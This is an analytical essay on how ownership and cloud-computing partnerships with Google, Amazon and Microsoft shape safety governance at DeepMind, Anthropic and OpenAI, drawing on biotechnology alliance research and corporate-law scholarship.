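Google's ownership also meant that DeepMind did not need to find a new investor every year or promise hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud companies, problems that still trouble OpenAI and Anthropic. It could spend years on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and Jumper their Nobel Prize. Pichai cites "world-class compute" as one of Google's strengths. Hassabis had negotiated the sale hoping to use Google's resources while running DeepMind separately.

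Common ownership also removes the simplest form of hold-up, because Google gains nothing by overcharging its own lab for chips. But researchers who lose control over their work have less reason to invest in it, as Grossman and Hart's theory predicts. This may help explain the low morale at DeepMind, although exhaustion and competitors' pay offers explain much of it.

An owned lab might also find it easier to delay a model. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without them. Google makes money from its search engine, cloud services and other products, so it can still pay its bills if Gemini is late. The missed deadlines of 2026 caused no funding crisis, but they did contribute to a change of leadership, so the person who orders a long delay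 may be less secure than the company.

### Full ownership and a minority stake

Google owns all of DeepMind but only a minority of Anthropic, so its legal powers over the two labs differ greatly.

| | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Google | Anthropic's managers and board |
| Who can change the mission? | Google | Anthropic's board and voting shareholders |
| Who can leave? | Individual employees, but not the lab | Employees, and the lab itself if it can find other suppliers |

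Google's control over releases can make DeepMind safer or less safe. If Pichai thought a Gemini model was dangerous, he could withhold it the same day, even if DeepMind's managers disagreed. A minority investor has no such power. Amazon could report the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 but could not order Anthropic to withdraw the model. But Pichai could also release a model that DeepMind's managers wanted to hold back. They would have no independent board to appeal to, and the company itself runs the safety checks that Google (2026) describes.

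Full ownership also makes it easier to change the mission. Google rewrote its own AI principles without needing anyone else's consent, but it has no ordinary vote on changing the public purpose in Anthropic's charter. The difference is smaller for detailed safety policies, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without changing its charter or asking shareholders.

The founders' failure to gain independence in 2021 matters most when it comes to leaving Google. Anthropic can move some of its future work from Google's chips to Amazon's, at some expense, and keep its models, staff and purpose, but DeepMind cannot leave Google with any of these. Its people have to start again elsewhere, as its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did in August 2026 when he and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make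 decisions that did not serve its purely financial interests. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and provide its cloud services.

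## Precedents from biotechnology and other industries

Small biotechnology companies have bargained with much richer partners since the 1970s. A typical company has a promising idea for a drug and enough cash for a few years. Testing the drug on people takes longer than that and usually ends in failure. The company therefore forms an alliance with a large pharmaceutical firm, which pays for research in return for rights to the results. The partner often runs the later trials and sells the drug, and it often has competing drugs of its own.

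Frontier labs are in a similar position to biotechnology companies, whose alliances are the closest well-studied precedent for the labs' own partnerships. Sytch and Bubenzer (2008) describe early-stage alliances to find new drug targets and later-stage ones that cover clinical trials, regulatory approval and marketing. Researchers can study the terms closely because US securities rules require listed companies to publish many of their important contracts.

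### Cash and control

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, examined 200 alliances and counted how many of 25 control rights went to the company providing the money. The rights included managing clinical trials, manufacturing the drug, and shelving the project. Research firms with more money kept more of the rights.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole had predicted this in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). Suppose a project is worth 100 if the research firm controls it, with 60 going to the firm and 40 to its partner. If the partner has control, the researchers put in less effort and the project is worth only 80, with 15 going to the firm and 65 to the partner. The partner would give up control for any payment above 25, and the firm would pay up to 45 for it, so they should agree on a price in between. But a firm that cannot raise 25 has to leave control with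 the partner, and the project is worth 20 less.

Case studies in *Supplemental Materials for “The Control of Technology Alliances”* (1998) show how this bargaining worked. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed new ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and a veto over other alliances. ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a partner would prolong negotiations until ImmuLogic ran short of money. It sold shares to the public in May 1991, signed an alliance seven months later, and kept an equal role in planning US marketing.

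The third company, Repligen, accepted a lower royalty from Eli Lilly to keep control of manufacturing. Its control rights did not oblige Lilly to keep paying, and Lilly cancelled the project in 1995, three months after extending it, because its priorities had changed.

Lack of money may not explain the whole pattern, because a firm that is short of cash may also be badly run. ALZA's managers had directed its research poorly for years, which gave Ciba-Geigy another reason to want control. Ciba-Geigy got formal control, but ALZA's scientists evaded its middle managers or ignored their instructions. In November 1981, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back.

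### Alliances signed when money is scarce

If a lack of cash forces small firms to give up control to larger partners, they should get worse terms when investors stop buying biotechnology shares. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) tested this in *Do equity financing cycles matter?* with 200 alliance agreements from 1980 to 1995. Agreements signed when firms could raise little from outside investors were more likely to give the larger company most of the control and were significantly less successful than other alliances. The parties were also unusually likely to renegotiate them if financial markets later improved.

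The poor results could have other causes. A firm short of money might offer a partner its weaker projects or lose good researchers. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), an earlier version of the study, found the lower success rate among agreements that were signed during a funding drought and also gave the partner most of the control. This suggests that control contributed, although the firms that kept control in bad years may simply have been the strongest.

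The renegotiations are better evidence that scarce funding had distorted the original terms. In the example above, a firm that could not raise 25 during the shortage could do so once investors returned, buy back control and share the extra 20 with its partner. If the partner had received control because it was better at running the project, a stock market recovery would have given neither side a reason to change the contract.

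OpenAI's history with Microsoft fits this pattern. OpenAI accepted exclusivity when it was a small lab with few other sources of computing power, and regained its freedom in stages as other investors and suppliers became available. The comparison is weaker for Anthropic today. Going public helped ImmuLogic because it lacked money, whereas Anthropic has plenty of cash but is short of chips.

### Staged payments and the right to stop

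A partner with few board seats or votes can still control a project by deciding whether to keep funding it. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2007) analysed 125 contracts for early-stage research and found staged investment throughout. Some partners also received convertible shares, board seats or protection against dilution, and their rights varied with the size of their stake. The staged payments that Amazon and Google agreed with Anthropic are therefore an ordinary way to finance uncertain research.

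Partners also worry that researchers will spend the money on something else. Lerner and Malmendier argue that a right to terminate is the best protection when a contract cannot specify the research in detail. The partner can end the agreement and take broad rights to the results, which discourages the researchers from diverting money to other projects. Ending the agreement is also costly for the partner, which gives it less reason to do so just to seize the results. Consistent with this argument, termination rights were more common among the 580 biotechnology research agreements they studied when the research was hard to specify.

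If a lab used a partner's money for safety research, the partner could see the lab as diverting funds, as a biotechnology firm might. A contract that counted safety testing as part of developing a model would prevent this dispute, while one that paid only for released products could make it worse.

### Whether partners get the weaker projects

A small firm usually knows its own drugs better than a buyer does, so it might sell the bad ones and keep the good. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the market for used cars. Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman (2017) report in *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?* that the management scholar Gary Pisano found evidence of it in 260 biotechnology projects. They object that he counted each disease a drug might treat as a separate product, although companies rarely divide the rights to a drug that way.

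Their own study followed drugs that 170 biotechnology firms took into human trials between 1980 and 2012. Of those licensed from another firm in phase I, the first stage of human testing, 23% reached the market, compared with 21% of those developed in-house. In phase II the rates were 29% and 30%. But the samples of licensed drugs were small. With only 48 in phase I, the true success rate could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower, so the study rules out only a severe lemons problem. It also excluded joint development and deals with traditional pharmaceutical companies, so it does not directly test Pisano's result.

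Neuberger and colleagues suggest that buyers avoid bad drugs because regulators require detailed trial records, which a buyer can inspect before it signs. A buyer can still be unlucky, as the Danish company Lundbeck was in 2008 when it paid $100 million for European rights to an Alzheimer's drug that failed six weeks later. By contrast, Genentech committed less than $60 million to a 1995 deal with the smaller company Idec and received a majority interest in Rituxan, a cancer drug with sales of about $5 billion a year by 2008. Neither seller seems to have known what would happen.

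Small firms may also accept a low price because a respected partner improves their reputation. *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* (2005) found that inexperienced biotechnology companies received much lower payments for their first alliance, although jointly developed drugs were more likely to advance in trials. Investors valued the companies much more highly after these alliances. Poor terms in a first contract may therefore be partly payment for an endorsement, as well as a sign of exploitation by the partner.

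### Taking money from a possible competitor

A large partner may copy the technology it pays for. In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) asked when new companies accept this risk. They studied 701 US technology ventures over 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. All the ventures had attracted professional investors, so most of them probably had some choice of investor. About one round in five included an established company.

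The need for money had the strongest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the size of a funding round raised the probability of taking a corporate investor by 10%, and a similar increase in the need for manufacturing raised it by 4%. Ventures were also more likely to accept a corporate investor in later rounds, when their products were harder to copy or redirect, and in industries where secrecy protected inventions well. Strong patents made no significant difference, perhaps because a patent reveals information to competitors. The study measured patents and secrecy by industry, so it cannot show how well a particular venture was protected.

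OpenAI needed more money than most investors could provide, but it took Microsoft's investment in 2019, when it had no major product, instead of waiting until it was harder to copy. The study describes the choices ventures made but does not show whether those that took corporate money early suffered for it, so it does not prove that OpenAI made a mistake.

In interviews, corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred to stay off a venture's board, because a director has to serve the venture's interests. A former head of Sun Microsystems' investment arm said the interests of a corporation and a venture were "seldom, if ever, aligned". Microsoft may have had a similar reason for never using its right to appoint an OpenAI director. If so, a partner's absence from a lab's board is poor evidence that the partner wants little influence.

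### Genentech and Roche

Genentech, founded in 1976, was one of the first companies to make drugs by genetic engineering. In 1990 the Swiss drug company Roche bought 60% of it for $2.1 billion, of which nearly $500 million went to Genentech itself. The purchase gave Roche majority control, but it let Genentech run its own research for most of the next two decades.

Roche had good commercial reasons for restraint with Genentech. It had bought the company for its scientists, who could leave if they disliked their new owner. The shares Roche didn't own stayed on the stock market, so Genentech could reward staff with stock in their own company. Roche also gained rights to sell Genentech's drugs outside the United States, so it could profit from the research without directing it.

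In June 1999 Roche used an option to buy all the Genentech shares it did not already own, but within weeks it sold some of them back to the public. The sale raised money for Roche and let Genentech keep paying its staff in stock. Roche chose to give up full ownership, which suggests that it saw value in keeping Genentech partly independent.

A new agreement with Genentech limited how Roche could buy the shares back. Roche had to either win a majority of the other shareholders' votes or pay at least a fair value based on two investment banks' estimates. Those conditions mattered in July 2008, when Roche offered $89 a share for the 44% of Genentech it did not own. Genentech's independent directors rejected the offer as too low. Early in 2009, Roche took a lower offer of $86.50 directly to shareholders, and in March the directors accepted $95 a share, or about $46.8 billion in total.

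The directors' resistance raised Roche's first offer by $6 a share, or roughly $3 billion in total. They could not keep Genentech independent, because the agreement protected the other shareholders' money but gave nobody a permanent right to refuse a sale. Roche wanted to cut duplicated costs and use Genentech's cash freely, and its rights to Genentech's new drugs abroad were due to expire in 2015. Roche had come to believe that these gains outweighed the benefits of separate ownership.

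After Roche bought Genentech's public shares, it kept the company's research and early development as a separate unit in California. Genentech therefore retained some independence, but this depended on Roche's choice, as DeepMind's independence depends on Google's. Anthropic is better protected than either because no commercial partner can outvote its founders.

### Regeneron's limit on Sanofi

Regeneron, a biotechnology company, took money from a large partner without giving it control. In 2007 the drug company Sanofi agreed to fund Regeneron's research into antibody drugs and increased its stake in the company from about 4% to about 19%. The agreement included a standstill, which is an investor's promise not to buy more than a set percentage of a company's shares or try to take it over. The 2014 version capped Sanofi's stake at 30%.

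Regeneron also limited how Sanofi could vote. On most matters Sanofi had to follow the board's recommendation or divide its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, though it could vote freely on a sale of Regeneron. It could propose one independent director once its stake reached 20%. Unlike Amazon, which can waive the cap on its stake in Anthropic, Sanofi could not lift the limit without Regeneron's consent.

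In 2020 Sanofi sold nearly all its Regeneron shares for about $11.7 billion, but the companies continued to develop and sell drugs together, including Dupixent, a very successful treatment for eczema and asthma. Regeneron's strong results probably helped the arrangement last, because a company with valuable drugs can find other partners.

Regeneron's standstill agreement with Sanofi protected it from a takeover but did not require Sanofi to keep paying for research. Sanofi let their agreement to discover new antibodies end in 2017, and Regeneron had to fund that work itself. An AI lab with a similar standstill would be protected from a takeover, but its supplier could still refuse to renew a contract for chips.

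### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up comes from the car industry. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. It also bought 60% of Fisher's shares that year, and it bought the rest in 1926.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian used GM's purchase of Fisher Body as an example in their 1978 article on hold-up. They argued that demand for closed cars grew much faster than expected and that Fisher exploited its contract with GM. Because the contract's definition of cost left out interest on capital, Fisher could profit by hiring extra workers instead of buying machines. They wrote that Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's, and that GM bought the company to end the abuse.

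Several scholars who reexamined the records rejected this account in 2000. Ronald Coase's *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* found that Fisher had built most of its new plants close to GM's. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber's *The Fable of Fisher Body* described a relationship based on trust and attributed the merger mainly to GM's wish to coordinate production and secure the Fisher brothers' services.

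The ownership figures also make deliberate waste seem unlikely. If Fisher spent an unnecessary $100 on labour, it could charge GM $117.60, for a profit of $17.60. GM's 60% stake would leave Fisher's other shareholders only about $7 of that profit, and their largest customer and majority owner would be able to see the waste. However, the Fisher brothers shared control of the votes until 1924.

Klein replied that the contract had worked well at first and broke down in the mid-1920s, when GM needed Fisher to make large new investments, including a plant in Flint, Michigan. This is more plausible than the original account, but Coase disputed it too. He also cited A. O. Smith, which made car frames for GM for decades under ordinary contracts. A. O. Smith had invested heavily in equipment to serve GM, yet neither company seems to have exploited the other.

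Robert Freeland argued instead in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000) that buying Fisher made GM more vulnerable, because GM then depended on the Fisher brothers' skills and they could threaten to leave. A company that buys an AI lab faces the same risk, because it gets the lab's models and computers but cannot own its researchers.

One badly reported case cannot refute the hold-up theory, but economists repeated this case for two decades because it fitted the theory so well. The apparent rise in cloud companies' fees for selling Claude also fits the theory, so it warrants the same caution until someone can see the contracts.

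### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The alliance studies measure who controls research and whether projects succeed commercially or in trials, but not whether a partner made a product less safe. Their finding that partner control can reduce success therefore does not show that Amazon or Google would weaken Anthropic's safety decisions.

Drug companies also make safety decisions under much closer supervision than AI labs do. A partner eager for sales may press a small firm to hurry, but neither can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has judged the evidence of its safety and effectiveness. An AI lab generally decides for itself whether its tests are good enough. Governments can intervene, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but that was an emergency order after the model's release. There are therefore fewer checks to stop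 commercial pressure on an AI lab from affecting the public.

The regulator also helps the partners, because both can study the records it requires. A cloud company deciding whether to sell a lab's model has no comparable set of standard trial results, so it has to trust the lab or run its own tests, as Amazon did with Fable.

Patents may give small drug companies another advantage over AI labs, but the studies suggest that it is smaller than it looks. A firm with a patent on a molecule can show it to a partner and sue if the partner copies it, while AI labs rely heavily on secret methods and on model weights that anyone with access could copy. But strong patents did not make the ventures that Katila and colleagues studied more willing to take corporate money. Lerner and Merges found that, among research firms with little money, those with more patents gave up more control rights.

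The need for computing is a sharper difference between the industries. A drug company that loses its partner may have to delay a trial while it looks for money, but it can keep the molecule, and its existing results remain valid. The closest equivalent to a lab's cloud provider is a partner that manufactures the drug, and a drug company can usually build up stocks before it changes factories. A lab cannot store Claude's answers in advance and needs working computers for every customer request, so a supplier that withdrew could interrupt sales of a finished, thoroughly tested model as well as research on the next one.

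## The dispute over whether partner dependence weakens safety governance

All sides accept that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their partners, but they disagree about whether this weakens the arrangements meant to put safety above profit. Some legal scholars think it makes those arrangements nearly worthless. The labs defend their dependence as necessary to have any influence over AI, and others think competition would push the labs to favor profit over safety even without partners.

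### Guardians who cannot afford to refuse

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells. Directors who want to avoid such a bid may start polluting first.

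*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies this theory to AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but the chapter argues that "superstakeholders" pose a greater danger. These are employees and suppliers who own part of a lab and provide work or computing it cannot operate without. They want profit as much as other shareholders do, and they can also stop the lab from operating. Sam Altman once acknowledged that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

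Even guardians who care only about the public may give in to such a partner. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, imagines a lab that could release a product worth 5 to society, or 15 if it first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to withdraw its funding unless the lab releases the product at once. Refusing would close the lab and leave society with 0, so the guardians release the less safe version, and society loses 10. If the less safe version were worth −5, they would refuse, the lab would close, and society would lose the 5 that the safer version would have provided. Only guardians determined to avoid risk above all else would always resist, and Weiss thinks they would harm society.

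The example assumes that the investor would carry out its threat to walk away. Anthropic's directors might reasonably doubt such a threat from Amazon or Broadcom, because both would lose so much by ruining the company.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School adds that a competitor can hire a constrained lab's staff and use their knowledge without the constraints, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. According to Matteo Gatti's Jotwell review of his article, Tallarita also expects investors to prefer labs whose rules leave more room for profit. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

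This view would look much weaker if guardians imposed a large loss on a lab and its partners and the decision held. That has not yet happened at any frontier lab. Anthropic's managers, not its trustees, refused the Pentagon's terms, and Gadinis (2026) notes that the trust "has never been stress-tested". Some evidence from Europe, where foundations control many companies, is encouraging. The Harvard chapter cites research that finds these companies fairly profitable and suggests they are better able to keep to their purpose. They do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter says Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do so because they serve one-year terms.

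Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reply that directors who guard a company's mission may also do too much. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli producer's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, then gave the producer everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors had a similar effect in 2023, endangering investors' money and possibly making the lab less safe.

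Both boards acted, so the claim that guardians never will is wrong. But both cases support the narrower claim that guardians cannot make a decision last when someone else controls what they need to enforce it. Unilever could still supply what the Israeli producer needed, and Microsoft could still hire OpenAI's staff.

Fried and Reiter approve of the "kill switch" that let Anthropic's shareholders end its trust, because it discourages trustees from overreaching. The founders and employees who now appear to hold that power are less likely than Amazon to use it to benefit a cloud company, but many of them would also count as superstakeholders in the Harvard chapter's sense.

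### Control through the cloud

Political economists pay more attention to who owns the computing infrastructure. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote in 2023 that "There is no AI without Big Tech", a line that van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues quote. In *Big AI* (2024), van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari examine how Amazon, Microsoft and Google support the industry through cloud services, partnerships, acquisitions and investments, and argue that AI creates new dependencies as it moves from research into everyday business use. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model for anyone to download does little to loosen large companies' hold on the computing needed to build the next one.

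If critics of partner dependence are right, a cloud company can shape a lab's plans long before the lab's board votes on them. A lab that expects chips for a new chatbot, but not for two years of safety research, will plan to build the chatbot. Leaving the partnership may also become harder over time. The FTC staff found that the partnerships included plans to jointly develop the cloud companies' chips around the labs' models. This gives a lab better chips but ties its software more closely to one supplier.

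Labs with their own data centres have also abandoned safety or public-benefit commitments, which suggests that renting computers is not the main problem. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Elon Musk's xAI, which built its own data centre, started as a benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status after about a year. Those who blame dependence on suppliers can answer that Google and xAI had no independent safety body for a supplier to weaken. A fairer comparison would be a lab with both a trust like Anthropic's and its own data centres, but no frontier lab clearly has both.

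People who think partner dependence weakens safety governance can argue that cloud companies rarely need to make threats, because labs already know what their suppliers want. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the theory fits both a lab that obeys its suppliers and a lab that defies them, neither case is evidence for it.

### The price of staying at the frontier

The labs argue that they cannot make advanced AI safer without the computing power to build it. OpenAI justified its restructuring by saying that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, Altman told employees in May 2025 that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Some former employees disagreed and urged a federal court in California to take OpenAI's original non-profit constraints seriously.

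Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer gives a lab a clear economic advantage, but more time for testing gives its researchers more confidence that the model is safe. He said Anthropic wanted to avoid being "railroaded" into launching a model it was unsure about.

Partners give the labs something valuable in return. For example, FTC staff found that the labs got computing at a discount. Weiss is sceptical of the labs' safety structures, but also warns that unusual structures may drive away the money and talent that responsible development needs.

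Labs can use this argument to justify almost any concession. If a lab must stay at the frontier to influence safety, and needs its partners to stay there, refusing them will always seem to reduce its influence. The argument would fail if labs took their partners' money and then behaved no more carefully than their competitors. Anthropic's best answer so far is that when it promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI matched the promise. A lab far behind the frontier would probably have found it harder to get OpenAI to follow.

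### Competition and ambition

Competition and the founders' own ambitions might explain the labs' conduct without any pressure from partners. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Managers who believe that have a reason to hurry even if Amazon and Google never ask them to. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, question whether the labs' unusual structures can survive such competition.

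The Harvard chapter also discusses whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safety. It gives no simple answer, because the founders wanted both to compete and to develop AI without focusing on profit.

A case in which a lab weakened a safety decision at a partner's request, with no competitor close behind, would be strong evidence against this explanation. No public case clearly fits that description. But competitive pressure comes partly from the partners themselves, because they fund competing labs. Amazon and Microsoft have each backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. If partners gave up all influence over Anthropic's decisions but kept funding its rivals, Anthropic would still feel pressure to hurry.

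### Partners with more to lose

Large partners might instead make labs more careful, because the partners have more to lose from an accident. Microsoft held back Grok 4 over safety concerns, and Amazon reported the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments of the danger. A cloud company with a large stake in a lab similarly has capital at risk.

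The comparison with insurers is imperfect because an insurer pays when a model does harm but earns nothing extra when the model sells well, whereas a cloud company shares in the sales. A shareholder's losses are also limited. If an accident did $3 trillion of damage and bankrupted Anthropic, Amazon would lose the value of its shares and some unpaid bills, but as a shareholder it would not normally owe the victims anything. It would be more exposed to liability if it had sold or run the model itself. Partners therefore have the most reason to be careful with models they put in their own products.

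Microsoft put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, despite OpenAI's warning to go slowly, which is strong evidence against the view that partners are cautious. The best reply is that Bing was far behind Google, so Microsoft had a lot to gain and few users to lose. That may explain the launch, but it also means that a partner's caution depends on its position in the market.

Partners can also value a lab's safety governance as a selling point. On 10 November 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a conference whether people would have more confidence in technology from a non-profit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes this as praise for OpenAI and a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. A week later, OpenAI's non-profit board used its control to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft helped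 him return.

### Several suppliers and limits on shares

Using several suppliers weakens the threat in Weiss's example. Suppose the lab could replace the investor, but the delay would reduce the value to society by 4. The guardians could then defy the threat and add the safety feature, producing a value of 11 instead of accepting 5. Defying the threat is better as long as the delay reduces the value by less than 10.

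Both labs already use more than one compute supplier, which requires extra engineering work and often makes their computing less efficient. The protection is weakest during a shortage, when other suppliers may have no capacity to rent, and it fails if every supplier wants the same early release.

Anthropic's partners already hold non-voting shares. Withholding votes seems to have cost Anthropic almost nothing, since the partners that bought at the listing paid the same price as the public paid for voting shares. But non-voting shares don't protect Anthropic against losing its computing power.

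Anthropic has ownership caps, but Amazon and Google can waive the caps that apply to them. A cap that only Anthropic's trust could lift would be stronger, as Regeneron's limit on Sanofi's stake was. But Anthropic would then have to raise more money elsewhere, and a partner with a smaller stake would have less reason to treat it well.

OpenAI's caps on investor profits, since abandoned, were meant to limit investors' demands on the lab. Weiss gives two reasons to expect little from such caps. A technology company that invests in a lab can also profit in other ways, such as by selling cloud services or getting new models early. And an investor near its cap has little more to gain from the lab's long-term success, so it may oppose spending money now on safety work whose benefits come later.

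### Changing the contracts

No published contract gives a lab the right to suspend payments during a safety pause. Suppose a contract worth $10 billion a year let a lab suspend 30% of its payments for up to three months, saving the lab up to $750 million. If the supplier could recover 80% of that by renting the machines to someone else, a three-month pause would cost the supplier $150 million. With one such pause expected every five years, the supplier would need to charge about $30 million a year for the right, or 0.3% of the contract. If there were a glut of computing capacity, the supplier might recover only 20%, and the charge would rise to $120 million a year, or 1.2%.

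The hardest part would be defining a safety pause, because a lab with falling sales could declare one to escape its bills. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the reason, but the lab might then have to share sensitive test results with the evaluator before it could afford to stop. Lenders who financed the machines would also want compensation for the less certain income.

Labs could also publish their partners' rights. Anthropic has published its investment agreements but not its cloud and resale contracts, and OpenAI has not published the full texts of its agreements. A regulator could require labs to disclose any term that affects release dates, testing or access to models, while letting them keep prices secret. Each supplier would then learn what the others had obtained and might demand the same. Publication would show whether the labs had accepted terms that discouraged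 cautious releases, though it would not remove any partner's rights.

The Harvard chapter suggests changing what superstakeholders gain from the lab. Employees could receive more shares if the lab met its safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and serious harm might appear only after the usual three-year performance period. Another proposal is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would dilute existing owners, giving them a reason to defend the mission. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom create nearly the opposite incentive, because their terms get worse when revenue falls short.

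According to the chapter, private start-ups were unlikely to find enough lenders willing to accept low returns for a social purpose. Anthropic can now sell securities to the public, so it could test whether such lenders exist.

### Public computing and public rules

Governments could provide computing to labs whose suppliers withdraw, but public machines on the scale of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer could support only independent safety research and testing, not a commercial frontier lab. Britain committed £225 million to Isambard-AI in 2023, and Anthropic's computing commitments for the year to September 2027 average roughly that much every day and a half. Relying on public machines would also make a lab dependent on the government, and the Pentagon dispute showed how a government may treat a lab whose restrictions it dislikes.

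Tallarita thinks changes to companies and their contracts can help only for a while. Corporate governance usually deals with the unexpected by deciding who controls an asset, but that is useless if nobody can switch the AI off. Board Agenda (2023) quotes his conclusion that the government should "quickly recognise its inevitable role in AI safety". Toner and McCauley also want regulation.

Rules that applied to every lab would reduce pressure from both competitors and partners, because a partner gains nothing by demanding a release that the law forbids. Regulators would need to judge models whose dangers the labs themselves find hard to measure, and either apply the same rules to labs in other countries or persuade foreign governments to do so.
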